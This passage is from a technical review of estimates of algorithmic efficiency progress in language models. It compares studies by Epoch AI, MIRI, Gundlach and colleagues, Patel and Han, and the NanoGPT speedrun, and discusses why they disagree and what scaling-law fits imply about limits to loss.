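Aaron Scher used the fixed-capability method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Despite the title, the median of his trend lines is a 16-fold reduction a year. He expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. The line for one capability level implied a 30,000-fold reduction a year, which Epoch AI treats as an obvious outlier.

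A statistical model by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, also from 2025, gives an estimate much closer to the older figure. Epoch AI lists it as a 3-fold efficiency gain per year, with a 95% interval of 2-fold to 40-fold.

Comparing two models gives a similar rate. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, in 2025. Both used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The scores of OpenAI models that don't reason step by step show roughly how much more pretraining GPT-3 would have needed to match it. Epoch AI estimates in its newsletter that efficiency improved 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Even at the lower rate, the compute needed would fall 32-fold over five years. However, gpt-oss-20b does reason step by step, so some of its advantage probably comes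 from using more compute per answer.

After reviewing these results in early 2026, Ho guessed that the true rate was about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his guess might change from day to day. His guess is higher than his 2024 estimate mainly because it covers more of the training process and gives weight to the newer benchmark results.

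### Estimates from prices

Prices offer a way around the secrecy about training compute. Developers publish what they charge, so researchers can follow the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test. The price also falls when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder. Suppose the price of a given score falls fourfold in a year while chips deliver 1.3 times more computation per dollar. Better methods then account for roughly a threefold fall:

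4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, used this approach. They limited the main analysis to open-weight models, which many companies can host, to reduce the effect of changing profit margins. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their result on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, as a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Epoch AI had earlier found, without any correction, that prices for a fixed ability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year.

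*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes how closely this result agrees with Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months and Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold a year. The agreement supports the older estimates less than it seems to, because Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to pretrain models up to 2023, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running finished models in 2024 and 2025. A developer can make a small model cheap to run by training it for much longer, so the price can fall even as training becomes less efficient. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute per answer tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute.

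The evidence on energy use is less encouraging. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) divided models' energy use by their benchmark scores and found no detectable trend with release date on any of three hardware platforms. In 30 cases where a developer replaced a model with a successor of the same size, energy per point changed by a median of 3%. The best models were still 5 to 32 times more efficient than the oldest ones. These results are consistent with a falling price for a fixed score, because newer models score higher and the extra points may take more energy. But they suggest that the record-setting models in the other studies improved much faster than the typical release.

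Tadepalli's paper, published in October 2026, contains the newest overall estimate, a weighted average of 2.5-fold a year with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. He gave half the weight to the price result and split the rest equally among Ho and colleagues' rate, a similar rate for image classification and a rate from laboratory experiments of about 1.1-fold a year, which is far below the others. Leaving out the laboratory rate would raise the average to about threefold.

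He calculated his figure by reweighting earlier measurements. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, also bases its range of 3-fold to 60-fold on earlier studies. Neither estimate adds data on the models OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026.

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Ho and colleagues, as updated by Epoch AI | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
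| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, value of compute from Llama models | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Compute needed for fixed scores | 16× | 2–200× (80%, around a forecast of 20×) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model, mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | MMLU score at equal training compute | 2–5× | None given |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
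| Ho's 2026 guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four earlier estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× (95%) |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because leading developers rarely disclose training compute, and outsiders' estimates can easily be off by a factor of two. In the invented example with four models, suppose the last one used twice as much compute as the researchers thought. The fall in compute over two years is then 8-fold instead of 16-fold, and the yearly gain is 2.8-fold instead of 4-fold. One bad estimate can change the result that much when a trend line is fitted to only three models.

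A more serious problem is that laboratories differ in skill, whereas Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that they all have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows that this assumption distorts the result if the quality of a laboratory's methods affects how much compute it uses. Suppose one laboratory uses ten times as much compute as its rival and has methods that are twice as good. Its effective compute is 20 times larger, but the formula attributes the whole advantage to the tenfold difference in compute. The formula therefore overestimates the value of compute and attributes too little of the later improvement to better methods. If the same pattern held throughout the data, the formula would estimate a true gain of threefold a year as 2.3-fold.

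The error goes the other way if the laboratories with the best methods use less compute, perhaps because they can't afford more. The formula then underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates algorithmic progress. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating and accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his 2024 paper found. If that factor applies to the exponential growth rate, the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months. Nobody has shown that the bias is this large in the real data, but the published confidence intervals don't account for it.

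Distillation can also make training look more efficient than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that efficiency improved about sixfold a year when it excluded the models it identified as distilled, and about fivefold when it included them. The small difference is only partly reassuring, because companies often don't say which models they distilled. The paper suggests that even OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

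Benchmark scores can also rise because developers train for the tests. To check for this, the same paper compared benchmarks that major AI companies had reported in their own publications with benchmarks that none of them had reported. Models did slightly better on the reported ones, by about two months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result is not statistically significant. The test covered only 19 recent benchmarks, and it would miss any training that raised scores on both groups without making the models more useful. Ho thinks the problem justifies only slightly more doubt about estimates of fast progress, since models do apply some of what they learn to new tasks.

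The threefold and tenfold figures probably differ partly because they treat post-training differently. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study measured only pretraining. Estimates based on benchmarks include some of the ability that models gain in post-training, but developers publish too little about the compute used for researchers to count it properly. These estimates therefore leave out much of the compute behind the gains they measure, which makes training look more efficient than it is. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models delivered roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on tests such as GPQA. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training efficiency improves threefold a year, but gave no reasoning.

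### Whether the rate has changed

None of these estimates can show a gradual slowdown, and most assume there isn't one. Ho and colleagues' time term grows at a constant rate, so the fit produces a single average for 2012 to 2023 even if the rate changed during that period. They did test for a sudden change by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but only the 2017 cutoff showed a pronounced difference. They concluded that they had no strong evidence of a large speed-up and too little data to detect a smaller one.

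The confidence interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, is wide enough that a large slowdown could go unnoticed. If the halving time lengthened from 6 months to 12, the yearly gain would fall from fourfold to twofold and the logarithmic rate of progress would halve, yet both halving times lie inside the interval. Measuring the change over a shorter period would mean using fewer models, which would widen the interval.

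One result from the same study can look like evidence of a slowdown. Ho and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement between pairs of models came from scaling and how much came from better methods. They used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Better methods explained about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to one from 2016, but only 19% of the improvement from the 2012 network to GPT-3.

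Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the study, told MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, that this doesn't necessarily mean algorithmic innovation was slowing. A share depends on both parts of a total. Suppose efficiency triples every year while compute first grows twofold a year and later fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, the share of effective compute growth due to better methods falls from 61% to 41%:

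ln 3 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 2) ≈ 0.61

ln 3 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 5) ≈ 0.41

Besiroglu prefers the explanation that efficiency improved equally fast in both periods, because the growth of compute sped up around 2018 and tests for a changed rate showed no decline in algorithmic progress. The speedup in compute growth is well supported, but the tests could have missed a moderate slowdown in algorithmic progress, so the falling share is weak evidence for or against a slowdown.

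The newer estimates are higher on average, but this may not mean that progress has sped up since 2023, because they also measure progress differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allows a rough comparison using one method for both periods. It found that the capability scores of leading models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, it contributed about 0.27 units a year in both periods, based on the paper's average estimate of how compute affects scores. The rest of the improvement corresponds to an efficiency gain of 1.6-fold a year before April 2024 and 12-fold a year afterwards.

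This is the best sign of a speed-up in the observational data, but it is fragile. Estimating the value of compute from Llama 2 alone changes the gains to 1.2-fold and 6-fold. In the researchers' tests on artificial data with no acceleration, their detection method still reported one 38% of the time on average. The capability scores also include the benefit of longer reasoning, which doesn't necessarily make training more efficient.

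Even if the speed-up was real, it may have been temporary. Suppose reasoning brought a one-time tenfold gain, spread over two years, while everything else kept improving threefold a year. The measured rate would rise to about 9.5-fold a year during those two years, then fall back to threefold. Someone who began measuring in 2024 would see a slowdown when the two years ended, even though the rate of all other improvement had never changed.

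The estimates also stop too early to settle the argument about 2026. The price data end in November 2025, and the benchmark study appeared the following month. OpenAI's published losses cover the later period, but outsiders would need to know how much compute each model took to train to turn those losses into a rate of efficiency improvement.

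## Where the efficiency gains came from

Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute over roughly a decade. That gain could have come from many inventions arriving at a steady rate, or from a few large ones whose value grew as developers trained bigger models. If the inventions arrived steadily, efficiency should keep improving as long as researchers keep finding new ones. But if most of the gain came from a few, much of the measured progress came from buying more chips and would fade when the buying slowed.

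Writing for Epoch AI, Ho questioned the high estimates, including his own guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, would be about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He found that hard to believe because the two models' designs don't differ enough.

### Taking inventions out one at a time

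In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain piece by piece. They began with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a working model or swap it for an older version. Using a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they measured how much extra compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss.

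The largest efficiency gain from a single change to the transformer was 1.87-fold. It came from normalising before each block of the network instead of after it, as older transformers do. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range. AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters, was 1.67 times as efficient as an older rule. A better way of encoding each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave a 1.17-fold gain. The choice of schedule for shrinking the parameter adjustments during training made a difference of less than 5%.

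The gains also overlapped. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes that developers made to transformers after 2017, multiplying the gains gives a 3.55-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping out one part therefore exaggerates how much that part contributed, and multiplying gains from separate papers exaggerates their combined effect.

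Some improvements are hard to test on small models, so the researchers took figures from other studies. They put better data at about threefold and better ways of splitting text into tokens at about 1.6-fold. They allowed twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which divide the network into many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. The small-scale total is then

7.9 × 3 × 1.6 × 2 ≈ 76

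That is still about 290 times short of 22,000.

### Two lines with different slopes

The missing factor could be real if some inventions help large models more than small ones. The obvious candidate is the transformer, which replaced the LSTM from 2017 onwards. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and updates a running summary at each step. Details from much earlier in the text can fade from the summary, and no step can start until the previous one finishes. A transformer can use information from every earlier token directly, through a mechanism called attention, and during training it can process all the tokens of a passage at once.

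Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes on the same kind of web text, with up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these results to the compute that notable models used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold, close to the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

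They also compared the modern transformer with a "retro" version built from older components. The two curves had almost the same slope, so the later changes brought roughly the same small advantage at every size.

A simplified calculation shows why slopes matter so much. Suppose that the loss above the irreducible level is C^(−0.06) with an old method and C^(−0.09) with a new one, where C is training compute in arbitrary units. (The measured slopes were 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers.) The old method then needs C^1.5 to match what the new method does with C, and the efficiency gain is

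C^1.5 ÷ C = C^0.5

Now suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and nobody invents anything after year 0.

| Year | Compute used | Loss above the irreducible level | Compute the old method would need | Efficiency gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 0.66 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.58 | 8,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 0.51 | 64,000 | 40 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 0.45 | 512,000 | 80 |

The gain doubles every year, as it would if researchers kept finding better methods. If someone fits a formula that assumes the same slope for both methods, the widening gap will appear as new progress. But a developer who stayed at 100 units of compute would see the gain stay at 10, and anyone who compared each model with the new method instead of the old one would find no gain.

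Gundlach and colleagues used realistic figures to calculate the efficiency of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with steadily more compute. The models' calculated efficiency grew by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stayed at twice that of ordinary transformers. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless we know which older method it is measured against. Developers with large budgets also gained far more from the transformer than those with small ones.

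### Rebuilding the total

The other change whose value grew with scale was in how developers divide a compute budget between training a larger model and training on more text. In 2020 a paper led by Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, recommended putting most of any increase into size. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, and demonstrated it with a model called Chinchilla. If the budget grows a hundredfold, Kaplan's rule gives a model about 29 times larger trained on 3.5 times as much text, while the Chinchilla rule increases both tenfold. The two rules give similar results within the range that Kaplan tested, but Kaplan's wastes more and more compute at larger scales.

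To rebuild the history, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm of the total |
|---|---:|---:|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the calculation | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule together gave a gain of about 1,309-fold, and

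ln 1,309 ÷ ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88

These two changes thus make up 88% of the rebuilt total.

The total is about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. It averages 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, which is within Ho and colleagues' interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The two studies are compatible, but the interval is so wide that this agreement confirms little. Better data, better tokens, many small inventions or an error in the slopes could explain the 6.5-fold gap.

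### How much weight the reconstruction can bear

The largest transformers in these experiments took roughly 2e17 FLOP to train. The figures for 2023 depend on extending the curves across nearly five orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in slope produces a large error in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues tested this sensitivity by making the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller while leaving the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP unchanged. The total efficiency gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain in every case.

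An earlier version of the paper extended the calculation to 2025 and reached a total of 21,400-fold, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026). Ho used figures from that version when he reviewed the evidence. Because 21,400 is close to 22,000, the explanation looked more complete than it does now, although the two totals cover different years.

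The experiments may also be unfair to LSTMs, because developers spent years working out how to train large transformers well and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap or even change its slope. They also don't know which developers followed Kaplan's rule, so the 3.7-fold gain assumes a mistake that some developers may have avoided.

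Some later evidence suggests that the paper understates the importance of scale. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of sevenfold at 1e22 FLOP and 20-fold at 1e20 FLOP, respectively. These estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute.

The paper's analysis leaves out post-training and ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success, and small models may succeed too rarely, but it describes the evidence as inconclusive. The paper's experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grew across the sizes tested, but much weaker evidence for a 352-fold gain in 2023. They can't explain the faster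 progress that some estimates show since 2024.

### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025), who has worked in the field, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gains came from better training data. He compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, a 2025 family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3 performs far better, although its architecture and training set-up are practically the same. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests used to evaluate models. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests this. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from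 AI laboratories as far as he could tell.

Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed a test. Researchers could train a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each of those years, using the same compute every time, and see where the gains came from.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) describes an experiment much like this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 1e19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Over the whole period, better data brought a 12.0-fold efficiency gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 collection was far larger, and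 its makers had filtered it with a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

Changing both the recipe and the data improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains (12.0 × 3.7) would give 44-fold, which overstates the progress developers would have seen. Patel and Han consider the two sources of improvement mostly independent, because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the gap between 44 and 15 resembles the overlap in the ablations.

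The result also depends on the benchmarks. Training on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, gave much worse results than training on the 2019 web pages. Patel and Han think this is because little in the Pile helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of coding would probably rank the collections differently.

A more serious problem for the data explanation is that filtering seems to help large models less than small ones. A small model has little room for useless text, while a large model can absorb far more text and may learn something even from poor material. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, claims that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until no filtering at all works best. The transformer's advantage, by contrast, appears to grow with scale, so small experiments are likely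 to overstate the importance of filtering and understate that of architecture. Small experiments also miss much of the benefit of newer training recipes. According to Patel and Han, many of these recipes helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from failing, which doesn't appear as a saving in a small run.

Steven Byrnes combines the two explanations in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised heavily in February 2026. He thinks the transformer was a huge step, and all other changes to the core learning method since 2018 have probably improved efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He credits better data with a large role. He gives a limited role to engineering that makes fuller use of the chips, because no chip can run above 100% of its capacity.

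Byrnes also suspects companies count some engineering gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, the company may report a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, although it has only returned to its earlier rate. He thinks this double counting helps explain Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain each year.

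As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data) = 600

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. The others are guesses that fit the total, so the calculation shows that Byrnes's account is possible but doesn't confirm it. He stresses that he has never trained a language model.

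In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach gives data quality a smaller role. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens, where the original had apparently processed about 100 billion. But OpenAI had probably run the same small collection through the model around ten times, whereas Karpathy used fresh text throughout. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, with the amount of text held fixed, accounted for only a two- to fourfold saving, and that the rest came from using the text better.

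Better data also explains the faster, benchmark-based estimates of progress more easily than it explains the estimate by Ho and colleagues, who measured how well models predict ordinary text. Practice questions in mathematics can raise benchmark scores a great deal but need not make a model better at predicting ordinary text.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public competition has kept a detailed record of small improvements. Entrants compete to train a network in the least time to a loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips (Jordan, *modded-nanogpt*). The main contest uses a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Because the data stays the same, the gains have to come from the network, the training method and the software.

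Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 speedrun records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026) classified all the records with the help of an AI model and found that most of the speedup came from existing ideas, even though the records look like the steady stream of inventions that the transformer explanation lacks. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted techniques for 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the speedrun for 1.6-fold.

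The best-known invention is Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters introduced with the third record. The developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. Most contributions were simpler, and those that METR classed as shallow or moderate produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. One contributor gained 30% essentially by switching to a newly released library.

The gains per record did shrink. By January 2025, after 20 records, the time had fallen to 3 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The first record was the 45-minute baseline, so 19 improvements brought a 15-fold speedup, an average of about 15% each:

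15^(1/19) ≈ 1.15

The next 57 records took the time from 3 minutes to 1.43, an average of about 1.3% each:

(3 ÷ 1.43)^(1/57) ≈ 1.013

Progress also slowed in calendar time, from a 15-fold gain in about eight months to a roughly twofold gain in the next fourteen. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a further cut from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, about 3%.

This slowdown is weaker evidence of a shortage of new ideas than it appears. The first contestants started from a design much like that of 2019 and could borrow from five years of published research. Once they had caught up with that research, they had to invent more for themselves. Only one of the first 20 records rested on an original idea, compared with a third of the later ones. The record time also stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, but then fell by about 20% in three months.

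Hans Gundlach calculates that efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year when measured from the original GPT-2 instead of the 2024 baseline. He found similar gains in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, slightly larger in the small ones. That fits the paper's finding that ordinary improvements don't depend much on scale. But the speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, while the paper's experiments predict only 2.85-fold. Part of the difference may come from tricks that suit only this contest. Gundlach also thinks the experiments probably missed some inventions, in which case small improvements contributed more than the 12% in the reconstruction.

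### If compute stopped growing

If most of the measured gain came from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, that part would stop as soon as compute stopped growing, as it does in the worked example for a developer who stays at 100 units. Forethought cites the earlier version of the paper, which gives a gain of 21,400-fold with growing compute but only 155-fold at a constant 1e18 FLOP. Even the 155-fold gain came largely from the one-time switch to the transformer. At 1e16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they expect from a decade of better chips.

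New inventions of this kind would also be harder to find. A method that helps only in large runs can look mediocre in a small test, or even worse than the method it would replace, so researchers may discard it. Forethought points out, however, that if compute stopped growing after reaching a high level, researchers could go on finding new methods for some time, because the largest runs may have made methods worthwhile that nobody has looked for yet. No experiment so far can show how many of these methods there are.

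If the gains came from better data, progress would continue for a while, because developers can filter text, pay experts and write practice problems without larger training runs. Scores on the skills they target would keep rising, while the loss on ordinary text might hardly move. Ho noted for Epoch AI that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily than scale did. Longer reasoning and other post-training could also explain it.

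The supply of text would eventually limit the gains from data. The collections that Patel and Han tested are mostly different selections from the same crawl of the web, and selection can only improve so much. Artificial text might extend the supply, but Patel and Han didn't test it.

If progress comes from a stream of small inventions, it should continue at fixed compute. The speedrun is the closest thing to a test of this. With the same chips and target, contestants doubled their speed between January 2025 and March 2026. But they were borrowing techniques from a field whose budgets were growing quickly, and they would have fewer new ones to borrow if everyone's compute stopped growing.

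## How close the limits are

Some limits might apply to any method. Text is partly unpredictable, people have written only so much of it, and a model can't score above 100% on a test. Researchers know the distance to some of these limits much better than to others.

### What a power law implies

The scaling law that Ho and colleagues adapted for their estimate has a floor built into it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the following formula at DeepMind to more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

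L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss. The other two terms, the penalties for limited model size (N) and limited training text (D), make up the reducible loss.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against text. The best choice keeps the two penalties in a fixed proportion as the budget grows. If one of them became too large, moving compute toward it would lower the loss. Call the two exponents a and b. For the penalties to stay in proportion, N^a has to grow in step with D^b, which makes N grow as C^(b ÷ (a + b)), where C is compute. Both penalties then shrink as compute raised to the same power:

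ab ÷ (a + b) = (0.34 × 0.28) ÷ (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 90 times as much compute:

2^(1 ÷ 0.154) ≈ 90

Suppose again that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from larger training runs and threefold from efficiency. Each year then leaves 66% of the reducible loss, a fall of about a third. If efficiency stopped improving and only compute grew, each year would leave 78%, a fall of about a fifth:

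15^(−0.154) ≈ 0.66

5^(−0.154) ≈ 0.78

Even if algorithmic progress stopped completely, the time needed to halve the reducible loss would rise only from 1.7 years to 2.8. The delay would be far longer if compute had stopped growing too.

These percentages apply only to the part of the loss above the floor. With the unrounded constants, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.84 for a well-balanced run of 1e25 FLOP, of which only 0.145 is reducible. If compute grew 15-fold a year, the reducible part would fall to 0.095 after one year, 0.063 after two and 0.041 after three. Total loss would fall by less than 3% in the first year and by about 1% in the third. Every 90-fold increase in compute would still halve the reducible loss, though no amount would eliminate it. The rate of progress would therefore stay the same, even though total loss would appear to level off on a chart.

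### How much depends on the fit

DeepMind's constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it found the best constants, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. The paper had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the text penalty by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The new formula is

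L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

| | DeepMind's fit | Epoch AI's re-fit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Compute exponent | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Effective compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 90× | 49× |
| Yearly fall in reducible loss, 15-fold growth | 34% | 38% |
| Yearly fall in reducible loss, fivefold growth | 22% | 25% |
| Reducible loss at 1e25 FLOP (unrounded constants) | 0.145 | 0.095 |

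With the re-fit, the reducible loss falls faster, but there is a third less of it. The two formulas contradict each other at a scale developers have already reached. At about 2.7e25 FLOP, slightly more than Ord's figure for GPT-4, DeepMind's formula predicts a loss below 1.82, which is lower than the re-fit allows for a model of any size. The re-fit deserves more trust because it matches the reconstructed runs better. It also implies that developers should use about 20 tokens per parameter, as DeepMind did for Chinchilla, whereas DeepMind's formula implied about 70.

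In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the standard formula to four published sets of training runs, then looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed 14-fold to 146-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of that spread came from standard fitting programs stopping short of the best answer, but better software would not remove all of it. In an artificial example, two curves that both came within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold.

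A 146-fold disagreement equals less than two years of progress at 15-fold growth a year, or about three years at fivefold growth. The fits are therefore good enough to show that the reducible loss should keep falling for several years if compute keeps growing, but not to forecast the loss of a particular model.

The exponents may not be permanent. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that simple theory suggests values near 0.5 for both, and urged researchers to look for methods that raise them. If both reached 0.5, halving the reducible loss would take only 16 times as much compute. But *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) traces the exponent for training text to measurable properties of language, including how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as a model reads more of the preceding text. That property does not depend on a model's design, so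 new methods may be unable to change part of the slope. Design clearly affects the rest, since Gundlach and colleagues measured a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs.

### Why nobody knows the floor

Irreducible loss depends on the text being predicted. OpenAI's recent models have losses below 0.8, less than half of Chinchilla's floor, but OpenAI measures them on its own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary writing. A floor for web pages doesn't show how much further the loss on code can fall.

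Researchers also disagree on the floor for web pages. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured 77 public models on web text collected in August 2026. They used a floor of 0.317 per byte and repeated their calculations for values from 0.260 to 0.334. At about four bytes per token, that is a floor of 1.27 per token and a range of 1.04 to 1.33. These figures are lower than 1.69 and 1.82 partly because the text and the way it is split into tokens differ, but the range alone is wider than the whole reducible loss in the example of a 1e25 FLOP run.

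Measuring the floor directly is just as hard. The next word is easier to predict when more of the preceding text is available, so researchers have to estimate the unpredictability of text over longer and longer passages. These estimates converge extremely slowly, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), and it is unclear whether they are approaching a final value or just reflect the limited length of the samples.

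The choice of formula can also affect how close the limit appears. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), a Chinchilla-type formula gave a substantial irreducible loss for computer code, while a more flexible formula called Farseer, fitted to the same kind of data, gave one close to zero. The paper favours the low value because any sufficiently long stretch of code occurs only once in a collection, so only one continuation follows it. This is a weak argument about new code, because a programmer can continue an unfamiliar file in many ways even if each existing file continues in just one. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which fits scaling laws to models that process both text and images, also warns that a fitted irreducible loss may absorb other differences between models without identifying a true limit.

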